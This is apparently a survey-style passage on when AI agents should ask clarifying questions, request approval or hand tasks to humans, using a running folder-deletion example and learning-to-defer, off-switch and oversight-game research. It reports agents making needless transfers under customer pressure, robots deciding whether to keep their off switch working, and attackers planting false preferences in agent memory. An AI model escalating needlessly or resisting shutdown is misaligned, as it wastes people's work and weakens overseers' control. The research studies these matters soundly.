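A handoff occurs when someone other than the agent chooses the next action, regardless of who carries it out. When a support agent tells a customer to restart their phone, the customer presses the button but the agent is still in control. The agent also chooses the action in an approval request, since the human can only accept or refuse what it proposes.

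A handoff can last for different lengths of time:

- One step: a web agent keeps picking the wrong entry in a menu, so the user picks the right one and the agent carries on.
- A longer stretch: the user pauses the agent, works through part of the task and then returns control.
- The rest of the task: a customer service agent transfers a caller to a member of staff and plays no further part.

An agent can also escalate to a stronger AI model, which transfers control in the same way but doesn't involve a human. In the Atlas example, a stronger model might interpret the storage report correctly, but it couldn't authorize a permanent deletion.

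A person who takes control of a task does not automatically gain permission to act. If the principal wants to approve every permanent deletion, a storage administrator who takes over the Atlas task still needs that approval, unless the administrator already has authority to delete folders.

### When an answer or a yes is not enough

Suppose the principal has confirmed that the folder is atlas-2023 and has approved its permanent deletion, but the storage system is still partway through an operation that the agent can't interpret. The agent lacks the competence to predict what a deletion will do, and neither asking again what the principal wants nor getting a second approval would change that.

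Advice is sometimes enough. The administrator might reply, "It's rebuilding its index, so wait until the status is idle," and the agent could then finish the job. This works when the administrator can explain in a message what the agent doesn't know how to do. If the administrator has to read the logs, try something, look at the result and decide what to try next, passing every step through the agent takes longer than if the administrator did the work directly.

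A handoff also makes sense only if the recipient is likely to do better from that point on, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the transfer. Learning to defer makes this comparison for a single decision. On a long task, the comparison changes as the agent works, because each step alters the situation the recipient would inherit.

### Handing over before the damage

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extended learning to defer to treatments in which one decision affects the next. At every step $t$, with the patient in state $s$, their method compares two futures. In one the expert takes this step, and in the other the machine does. After that, both futures continue with the same mixture of machine and expert, because the method may defer again later. If the two futures are worth $V_E$ and $V_M$, and deferring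 costs $c$, the method defers when

$$\Pr\big(V_M(s,t) < V_E(s,t) - c\big) > \tau.$$

The method uses a probability because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond to treatment. It draws many possible models of the response from past data and calculates the share in which the future under the expert is better by more than $c$. The designer sets the threshold $\tau$.

Looking ahead lets the method defer before anything has gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues built an artificial task with eight states, one of them harmful. In three earlier states, the machine made bad choices that raised the chance of reaching the harmful one. The full method deferred in those earlier states, while a version based only on the immediate reward deferred once the harm had occurred.

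They also tested the method on simulated diabetes patients and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. Higher numbers are better, and the scale differs from task to task:

| Who decides | Artificial task | Diabetes simulator | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 | −15.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
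| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.7 | 35.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues' method | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |

The sequential method deferred on 34% to 51% of steps. It scored higher than the expert alone on every task, although its lead in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. So an expert who is better overall can still be worse at some steps, and a good deferral rule leaves those steps to the machine.

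The diabetes "expert" in these experiments was another computer policy, and the HIV "experts" were fixed courses of treatment; no doctor took part. Because these experts needed no time to catch up and each deferral lasted one step, the results support deferring early but leave out most of the drawbacks of a handoff. Joshi and colleagues also tested a rival method that deferred permanently, and it scored only 3.0 on the artificial task. That isn't a fair test of permanent transfer, because the rival method had no information about the expert's policy and never deferred on the diabetes task.

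Shaikh applies similar reasoning to a small language model that can escalate to a stronger one while it is still writing an answer. Let $b$ be the small model's estimated chance of success, $q$ the stronger model's chance, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating and $\kappa$ the cost of each of the $n$ steps that remain. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, the small model should escalate when

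$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{n\kappa}{L}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, $L = 100$, $\gamma = 20$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.8 with 100 steps to go and 0.7 at the last step. So the model should give up more readily at the beginning, when escalating saves it the rest of the work. But a few more steps may show whether it will succeed, and Shaikh's full solution accounts for the value of that evidence.

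In a first test on programming problems, Shaikh paired the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. With the same resources, escalating partway through gave better results than checking the finished answer. The test used a constant threshold, so it didn't show whether changing it over time helps.

Shaikh's $\gamma$ stays the same however late the model escalates, which is reasonable for a half-written answer that nobody has used. An agent that changes files can leave its successor more to do with every step. Suppose the administrator's time on the Atlas task costs 6. Before anything has been deleted, a handoff is worth $10 - 6 = 4$, which is better than the 0 from leaving both folders alone. Now suppose the agent tries the deletion first and it stops halfway. There is a 20% chance that the interruption has destroyed other data for good, at a loss of 100. The administrator's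 work also rises to 15, because someone has to reconstruct what happened. The handoff is now worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 - 15 = -27.$$

The agent should probably still hand the task over, because abandoning a damaged storage system could be worse. But by trying first, the agent has lost 31, and even a skilled recipient cannot be sure of recovering it.

An agent therefore needs to estimate its own reliability while it works. Lin and colleagues point out that a confidence score at the final step comes too late, and that the estimate should cover whether someone stepping in now would change the outcome. Handing over a task gains nothing if the agent is sure to fail but nobody else can do it either.

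### The cost of switching

People need time and concentration to take control, even for a single step. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, give this its own term. If $d_t$ is whoever has control at step $t$, the total cost is

$$\sum_t \text{harm}(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \sum_t \text{control}(d_t) \;+\; \sum_t \text{switch}(d_{t-1}\to d_t).$$

Here harm is the damage that the action $a_t$ does in situation $s_t$, and control is the penalty for having $d_t$ in charge for that step. The switching penalty applies only when the party in charge changes.

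Penalising switches favours fewer, longer takeovers. Suppose an agent is bad at steps 3, 5 and 7 of a ten-step task, and the human can do every step well. Each step the human takes adds a penalty of 1, and each switch adds 3. If the human takes only the three difficult steps, there are six switches, and the total is $3 + 18 = 21$. If the human takes steps 3 to 7 in one go, there are two switches, and the total is $5 + 6 = 11$. Joshi and colleagues' method penalises each deferred step but not the switch, so it would choose the three short takeovers.

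Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm learns from experience how well each driver and machine performs. They prove that its average shortfall compared with the best switching rule shrinks towards zero. For simplicity, they assume people drive equally well whether or not they have just taken over.

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, drop that assumption. Recordings of people driving alone don't show how they would drive after a sudden takeover, when the extra mental load may make them drive worse. So the researchers train the machine first on such recordings and then with control passing between the machine and a driver. In the second stage, the machine can learn to allow for how switching affects the driver.

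Both groups ran their experiments in driving simulations. The simulations can show which pattern of switching is best for an assumed penalty per switch, but not how long a real driver needs to look up, understand the road and steer safely. Software agents have the same problem in a milder form. A user who has been reading email while an agent works has to find out what is on the screen before choosing the next click. How much is lost in the switch depends on how long that takes.

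### When the recipient does not reply

The recipient of a task may also never take it over. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each person had a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to leave the decision to the user.

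Once Friday had handed over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a response, and colleagues wasted time gathered in meetings when none came. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself, even though it had handed it over for good reason. This worked better overall, but Scerri and colleagues report some dramatic failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

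Their solution was to plan a sequence of transfers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has control for up to five minutes and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include an action D, which gains time by changing the arrangements, for example by postponing the meeting.

To compare strategies, let $p(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ the cost of having waited until $t$. The strategy of waiting until time $T$ and then letting the agent decide is worth

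$$\int_0^T p(t)\,\big[Q_H(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt + \Pr(\text{no reply by } T)\,\big[Q_A(T) - W(T)\big].$$

Suppose the user's decision about a meeting is worth 10, and the agent's is worth −10 because it may cancel something important. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1, up to a maximum of 30. The user has a 70% chance of replying within five minutes, and those replies take two minutes on average. If the user hasn't replied by then, they won't reply unless someone postpones the meeting. Postponing subtracts 6, stops the waiting penalty from growing and gives the user an 80% chance of replying.

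| Strategy | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | −10 | −10 |
| Wait for the user indefinitely | 0.7 × (10 − 2) − 0.3 × 30 | −3.4 |
| Wait five minutes, then the agent decides | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10 − 5) | 1.1 |
| Wait five minutes, postpone, wait again, then the agent decides if necessary | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−5 − 6 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) | 4.1 |

An agent also has to plan any delays it uses to gain time. An early Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, when one longer delay would have bothered everyone else less. The later version planned ahead with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a sequence of actions under uncertainty. It ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about who should have control, which Scerri and colleagues judged consistently sensible. Users could also set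 firm rules, such as reserving a particular kind of decision for themselves.

Before the Atlas agent has deleted anything, it can delay with little harm by leaving both folders alone and telling the principal that the space won't be free tonight. Halfway through a deletion, it may not have that option. An agent that expects to need help should therefore stop at a point where nothing gets worse if the administrator is away until Monday.

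### What happens when people take over from web agents

Web agents provide some evidence on how much human control a task needs. Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, present a browser extension in which the agent displays its next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, take some steps and press "resume". The agent can see what the user did in the meantime. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks:

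| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps | Human's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Human alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Human and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Human and Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, users took over 0.73 times per task and kept control for one or two steps on average. These brief takeovers doubled the success rate. Users often stepped in when the agent was repeating an invalid action or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

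With Llama, the much weaker model, people did nearly half the steps and succeeded less often than they did alone. Taking over after a bad start may be worse than starting from scratch, but the difference is only about two tasks out of 27. People working with GPT-4o outperformed people working alone by an equally small margin. The users had also developed the tool themselves, so a newcomer might need longer to take over. Today's agents complete far more web tasks alone than GPT-4o did, so users have fewer occasions to take over and get less practice at it.

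Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, used the same extension with 20 people, each of whom did 20 tasks. Users took an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on set tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on tasks of their own choosing. (The totals given elsewhere in the paper, 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, imply a larger share.)

The participants fell into four groups. The first hardly ever stepped in, the second took over briefly and nearly always returned control, and the third switched back and forth throughout. The fourth stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Because a takeover can be a quick correction or the end of the agent's work, depending on the person, an agent can't assume that it will get the task back.

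Their reasons for taking over varied too. Some users handled things the agent couldn't, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. Others stepped in because the agent had ignored a price limit or because they hadn't said which brand of toothpaste they wanted. A clarifying question could have settled the choice of toothpaste without a transfer of control.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. Users rated an agent with such a model 36.8% more useful. The model outputs only "ask the user" or "continue", so it doesn't specify what kind of help the agent needs.

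In these two studies the user decided when to take over. In Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, the agent can also ask for help. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a test on 162 general research questions, with GPT-4o as the agent and another copy of GPT-4o as a simulated user. The simulated user had notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. Success rose from 30.3% without the simulated user to 51.9% with it. The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks. In 18% it gave no final answer, and the simulated user supplied one instead.

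Those 18% of tasks amount to a handoff of the last step, and they could account for most of the 22-point gain, because the notes often contained the correct answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it to the agent, but the user may have submitted it when the agent gave up. A second simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. Success with that user reached 42.6%, which is better evidence of what a more competent helper adds.

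Twelve people also tried the system, running several tasks at once. Some found it easy to return to a task because the system summarised what it had done. Others struggled, and one said that after missing a moment, "it's hard for me to go back." Many found long task histories overwhelming. Two participants took over to solve a website's anti-bot puzzle but couldn't get past it. A person who could solve the puzzle in their own browser may not be able to in the agent's, so a handoff can fail even when the recipient has the right skill.

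### Transfers to human staff

When a customer service agent hands a customer to a human, the transfer is usually permanent. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. In some tasks the agent should transfer the customer to a human, so it can fail by transferring a customer it should have helped or by keeping one it should have transferred.

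Agents sometimes transfer requests needlessly. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) lists 11 tasks that GPT-5-mini failed on this test, and in one of them the agent transferred the customer instead of troubleshooting. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes "unnecessary escalation", in which an agent transfers a request that it could have completed or refused. Transferring a request that the rules forbid is needless because the member of staff who receives it can only refuse it.

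Pressure from the customer can cause such a transfer. *XYEval* (2026), which tests how agents respond to bad advice, gives an example in which a customer demanded compensation for flights that had landed successfully, according to the airline's records. The agent explained this correctly, but gave in and made the transfer when the customer insisted on a supervisor. A real airline might want its agent to do so, since an angry customer may accept a refusal more readily from a person. But the agent had the facts and was able to settle the request itself, so the handoff only ended the argument.

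These cases show that unnecessary transfers occur, but not how common they are. The simulated customers also make transfers hard to score. $\tau^2$-Bench reports eight errors by simulated customers in the phone-company conversations that were checked. In all eight, the customer ended the conversation as if the transfer had already happened, before the agent could make it, so an agent that was about to do the right thing could fail. The test also doesn't measure the extra work and delay a transfer causes. No member of staff has to read the conversation, repeat the checks or apologise for the wait, so an agent that hands over too readily loses points only for the failed task.

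### What to put in a handoff record

The recipient's first job is to find out where things stand, and a good record makes this quicker. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for messages between people and agents who share work. When someone hands over at the end of a shift, the message contains a summary of the task, its current status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policies that apply. For the Atlas task it might look like this:

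| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Delete the old Atlas project folder. The principal has confirmed that this is atlas-2023. |
| Status | Nothing has been deleted. The storage system is partway through an operation. |
| Next action | Find out whether deleting a folder now is safe. |
| Blocker | The agent can't interpret the storage system's report (attached in full). |
| Policies | The principal has approved the permanent deletion of atlas-2023 only. The approval lapses if anyone adds files to it. |

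The line about policies prevents control from turning into permission. Without it, the administrator might assume that atlas-archive could go too.

Under CHAP, the recipient has to accept the handoff before the software reassigns the task. This guards against the failure in Electric Elves, where control passed to people who may not have noticed. The sender still needs a plan in case nobody accepts, such as a second person to try or a safe way to wait. Accepting also doesn't prove that the recipient has read the record. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol similarly can't stop a person from approving something unread.

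CHAP also keeps a permanent log of every message so that an auditor can later reconstruct who did what. But the people who tried Magentic-UI found long histories overwhelming, so an administrator who needs to act within minutes should get the short summary first and use the log only to check details.

A summary can mislead, though, particularly when the agent hands over a task because it doesn't understand something. If the agent describes the storage system as "busy" when the report contains a warning about a failing disk, the administrator may wait instead of making a backup. The agent should therefore attach the original report and separate what it observed from what it concluded. It should also list what it has already tried, including anything that can't be undone, because the administrator might otherwise repeat a step that has already done harm.

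CHAP is still a draft, and its designers list comparative studies as future work, so nobody yet knows how much time such a record saves. A study could give administrators the same half-finished task with and without the record, then measure how long they take to choose their first action and how often that action is correct.

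## Choosing among the three moves, and whether one could replace them all

An agent that needs help has to choose which kind to seek, and the three moves differ in more than their price.

| | Clarifying question | Approval request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes | Information about what the principal wants | Permission for one step | Control of the task |
| Who acts next | The agent | The agent, if the answer is yes | The recipient |
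| What the human must know | Their own wishes | What the step would do | How to do the work, and how far it has got |
| Can the agent keep working meanwhile? | Yes, on whatever doesn't depend on the answer | Yes, on whatever doesn't depend on the blocked step | Only on other tasks |
| Can it reuse the result? | Often, until the principal's wishes change | Only if the principal agrees to a general rule | Rarely |
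| How it fails | The answer is wrong, comes late or changes nothing | The human approves a bad step | Nobody takes over, or the recipient misunderstands the situation |

Being able to keep working matters most on long jobs. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver in time, but nobody had told it the deadline. Only the final choice depended on the deadline, so while the agent waited to hear, it could still find each supplier's current quote in a list full of drafts and outdated quotes and work out the total cost of each purchase.

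Answers to clarifying questions carry over to later tasks more easily than permissions do. Yan describes Janus, a permission assistant that turns a user's decision about one request into a broader rule. A test with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

A reviewer also has to understand the agent's proposal. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* mentions doctors who learned only over time how to interpret a computer's alerts about cardiac arrest. Even careful reviewers can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants reviewed an agent's code by testing it and looking at its output, but they did not make the one check that could have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others.

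### Three versions of the Atlas task

Suppose again that deleting the right folder is worth 10, deleting the wrong one is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a question or requesting approval subtracts 1 from the result, and handing off to the storage administrator subtracts 6. The principal rejects 90% of bad proposals when asked for approval. The administrator always achieves the full 10, because they can find out which folder is right, deal with the storage system, and make a backup before deleting anything, which the agent can't do.

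The agent might need help for any of these reasons:

- The folder is unclear. The agent is 70% sure that the principal means atlas-2023.
- The deletion may be unacceptable. The principal certainly means atlas-2023, but there is a 10% chance that they would object to losing it permanently, which would be worth −100.
- The agent may fail. The principal has named the folder and accepts a permanent deletion, but the agent has only a 60% chance of carrying it out properly, and a failure is worth −50.

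| Move | Folder unclear | Deletion may be unacceptable | Agent may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −23 | −1 | −14 |
| Ask which folder | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Request approval | 3 | 7 | −15 |
| Hand off | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the folder is unclear, a question nets 9, the full 10 minus 1 for asking. An approval request nets only 3, because it gains 7 from the correct proposals, loses 3 from the wrong ones that the principal misses, and loses 1 for the request itself.

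When the agent knows which folder the principal means but the deletion may be unacceptable, asking which folder loses 1 and gains no information. An approval request has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 100 - 1 = 7$.

When an agent may fail at a task, answering its question or approving its request doesn't make it more competent. Suppose the principal wants a folder deleted and approves the deletion, but the agent gets it wrong 40% of the time. Of the three moves, only a handoff is then better than doing nothing.

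If an agent can defer only by handing off the task, it compares the value of a handoff, 4, with the value of acting alone, and defers in all three cases. A handoff is worth 5 less than the best move when the folder is unclear, 3 less when the deletion may be unacceptable, and the same when the agent may fail, so the total loss is 8. The total loss rises to 10 if deferring always means requesting approval and the agent can also do nothing, and to 11 if it always means asking which folder.

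### The argument for keeping the moves apart

The case against a single "defer" action rests on these premises:

1. The moves make up for different things that the agent lacks.
2. Their costs depend on different things.
3. A rule that ignores these differences will sometimes pick a move when a better one is available.

Decision theory makes the difference in premise 1 precise. Let $A$ be the set of actions the agent is permitted to take, $b(\theta)$ its probability that the principal wants $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the expected worth of action $a$ when this agent carries it out. Its best choice is worth

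$$V = \max_{a \in A} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

An answer to a clarifying question changes the agent's beliefs, $b$. Approval adds an action to the set of permitted actions, $A$. A handoff gives the choice to someone with different beliefs, permissions and skills, so all three terms can change. Suppose the agent is certain that the principal wants atlas-2023 deleted but has been told to check first. Deletion isn't in $A$, so $V$ is 0. More information would leave $V$ at 0, while approval would raise it to 10.

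People who design and test agents draw similar distinctions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes laboratory agents that asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure, and other cases in which an expert had to diagnose a physical failure. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests when agents check with the user, treats needing permission as a reason to ask even when the agent knows every fact. Pochampally separates requests for permission from requests for facts because merging them hides whether a model lacks permission or facts.

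A single confidence score can't replace these distinctions. Lin and colleagues argue that it is too coarse for agents, which may need to defer, replan, ask or stop. An agent that is 60% confident of success might be unsure which folder to delete, whether the principal would accept the deletion, or whether it can do the job.

The three moves don't cover everything an agent might lack. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask if each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all. If nothing can satisfy the request, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the user's constraints. For example, a user might want 50 gigabytes freed by deleting a folder that holds only 30, and no answer about which folder they meant would solve that.

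Changing one circumstance at a time shows Premise 2 most clearly. If the principal uses the name "Atlas" in five tasks, one answer to a clarifying question can serve for all of them and subtracts only 1 from their total value. Five separate approvals subtract 5, and five handoffs subtract 30. If the principal's catch rate falls from 90% to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among its testers, the value of the approval request in the second version of the task falls from 7 to −0.6, but the handoff is still worth 4. If the agent has already begun the deletion and the administrator needs 15 instead of 6 to sort it out, the value of the handoff falls from 4 to −5, while the amount subtracted for a question stays the same.

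The three versions of the task support premise 3, but their numbers are invented. With other numbers, the loss could be larger or disappear.

### Approval as a question about preferences

An approval request looks like a yes-or-no question about whether the principal wants something done. If that is all it is, a single theory of asking can cover both approval requests and clarifying questions. Assistance games offer such a theory. In an assistance game, a human and an agent share a goal that only the human knows, so the agent has to learn it from what the human says and does.

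*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game of this kind. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The third option is effectively an approval request.

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off, the robot therefore gains

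$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

by waiting. When permanent deletion may be unacceptable, $U$ is 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so $\Delta$ is the smaller of 9 and 10. Subtracting 1 for the request leaves 8. The table shows 7 because its principal misses one bad proposal in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their reasoning exactly parallels the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

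A question can also be worth 8. The agent could ask, "Should I delete atlas-2023 or archive it?" Suppose archiving leaves the files on the drive and frees no space, so it is worth 0. If the principal answers accurately, the question is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$. That is more than the approval request is worth, so a well-chosen question seems able to replace it.

The extra point comes from assuming a more careful principal. If the principal says "delete" without thinking in one bad case out of ten, the question is also worth 7. Offering a choice may make people think harder, but the calculation doesn't show that it does. The question also works partly because the reply "delete" gives permission. An agent that had learned the same preference from the principal's old emails would still need permission if the principal had reserved the decision.

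The two moves differ when the agent is certain. As the robot becomes surer of $U$, $\Delta$ falls to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is rational. Suppose an agent is certain that deletion is worth 10, and its principal mistakenly refuses one good request in 20. Waiting is worth 9.5 on average, even if asking takes no time or effort, and acting at once is worth 10, so the agent acts. It wouldn't be entitled to do so if its principal had reserved the decision.

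Sometimes overriding a human does seem right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and argue that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning. The toddler's lack of authority explains it at least as well, because the parents decide where the car goes.

In later work on the off-switch game, whether the robot defers still depends on its beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

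An assistance game could represent permission by including a penalty for unauthorised acts in the human's goal. The agent would then request approval even when it was certain of the answer, because a yes removes the penalty. This is a sensible fix, but it adds a separate term for permission rather than reducing permission to information.

The game also doesn't let the robot ask ordinary questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is their robot's only source of information about its goal. The human can veto the robot's proposal but can't point it to a better one. This is why a perfect veto was worth less than a perfect answer when the Atlas folder was unclear.

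*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes questions in an assistance game. The agent simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct a mistaken action, then compares the value of asking with that of acting. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

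When mistakes are easy to correct, this agent often gains nothing by asking. Suppose it is 70% sure which folder to rename, and correcting a wrong name takes the principal as much effort as answering a question. Asking takes one unit of the principal's effort, while acting first takes 0.3 units on average. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% of the practitioners already work this way, checking the result once the agent has finished. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that users delegate all external actions to the agent, so it never needs permission.

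A better argument for treating permission as information is that permission is often a fact on record. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, defines authorisation as a function of the action, the request, the state of the world and the organisation's rules. The same request can be authorised in one situation and prohibited in another, and the agent has to look up the record that decides it. If company policy lets employees delete any project folder that has been inactive for two years, an agent can establish its authority to delete a folder by checking when it was last active.

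In that case, though, the agent can look up the rule without involving a human. Approval requests are for decisions that no existing rule settles, or that a rule reserves for a person.

Approval also does not establish that the action will do what the principal wanted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that an authorisation contains an estimate of the user's intent, not a verified fact. It praises a payment protocol that enforces exact limits on the amount, the merchant and the time, but passes along the user's open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. Software can't check whether the user will be happy with a purchase in the way it can check whether a payment is within its limit.

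### One call for help

The agent might not need to choose among the three moves, because it could signal that something is wrong and let the human decide whether to explain, approve or take over.

Overman and Bayati (2025) study a similar system in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, a fixed program proposes an action. The agent chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can let the proposed action through, substitute another, or shut the system down. In every other case, the proposed action goes ahead.

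Under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, an agent that gains by acting more autonomously provably can't make the human worse off. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask and the human learned to oversee near the lava. The system reached its goal without any violations, even though the human only picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and training reduced safety violations.

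So a single "ask" can prevent harm without the agent specifying what help it needs. However, this "ask" isn't quite an approval request, because the action goes ahead without review if the human chooses to trust, whereas an unanswered approval request would block it. The game also doesn't distinguish vetoing a step from taking over the work. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides and sets separate penalties for asking and overseeing. But the penalty for overseeing is the same whether the human corrects the action or shuts the system down.

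A general call for help makes the human find out what is wrong. In the three versions of the Atlas task, the best moves are worth 9, 7 and 4, an average of 6.7, while a handoff is always worth 4. If the human always identifies the problem correctly, a general call for help is better than a handoff as long as the effort of diagnosis reduces its value by less than 2.7. An agent that can say "I don't know which folder you mean" saves the human that effort. When the agent can't tell what is wrong, a general call for help is a reasonable fallback.

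### Adding actions to deferral theory

Supporters of deferral theory can reply that it isn't limited to two actions. They can add "ask" and "request approval", give each a penalty, and let the agent choose the best action. This is correct, and by saying it they accept the main point of the argument for separation. But the new actions also need to have the right effects.

*CAPTURE* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. It concerns personalised agents that must tell a real change in a user's preferences from one that an attacker has planted in their memory. The agent can accept the change, reject it or ask. Asking costs $\kappa$ and returns an answer that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and the agent then acts on that answer. If $e$ is its chance of error without asking, it should ask when

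$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon.$$

This is Mozannar and Sontag's rule for learning to defer, with $\varepsilon$ as the expert's error rate and $\kappa$ as the query cost. The reply settles the decision, as it does when the machine defers, even though the new action is called "ask".

In Pugnana and colleagues' more general treatment of questions, the machine combines its own input $x$ with the human's reply $h$ to make a prediction $g(x,h)$. Deferral is the special case $g(x,h)=h$, in which the machine adopts the reply as its output. Asking can therefore replace deferring in prediction tasks, but not for an agent that acts, because the agent may know the right action without being able or permitted to carry it out.

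Two papers from October 2026 separate choices that the original theory combined. One of them, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* by Montreuil and colleagues, separates consulting an expert from using the expert's answer unchanged. Suppose a machine's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4, and an expert's forecasts are always exactly 3 degrees too high. The expert's squared error is 9, so an ordinary deferral rule would never choose the expert, even if consulting were free. But if the machine subtracts 3 degrees from the expert's forecast, the error disappears, so consulting the expert is worthwhile for any fee below 4, measured in the same units as squared error.

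The machine has to learn this correction while deciding whether to keep consulting experts. Its corrections are poor at first, so a useful expert seems not worth the fee, but if it stops consulting experts, it never learns the correction. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore favours experts whose value is still uncertain. They prove that, under their assumptions, its average shortfall against the best possible policy of this kind shrinks towards zero. On weather data from Jena, its average cost, including fees, was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. As the consultation fee rose fiftyfold, the share of cases in which the method consulted an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%.

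This method describes a clarifying question better than the original rule does, because the machine keeps control after the reply. It leaves out permission, transfer of control and irreversible actions. An agent might reasonably correct a principal who often mixes up two folder names, but it may not reinterpret a refusal as approval. The method also assumes that the machine sees the true outcome after every round and that asking for an answer doesn't change that outcome. An agent's question can change what happens, for instance by reminding the principal that a colleague still uses the folder.

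In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil and colleagues separate who should decide from what information that person or model should receive. The system chooses an expert $j$ and a source of advice $k$ together, and pays for both:

$$\text{cost}_{j,k} = \text{loss}_{j,k} + \beta_j + \gamma_k.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the advice. With no advice, this reduces to ordinary deferral. An expert who does poorly alone may become the best choice with the right advice. For example, a junior administrator who has the full storage report may do better than a senior one who has only a summary.

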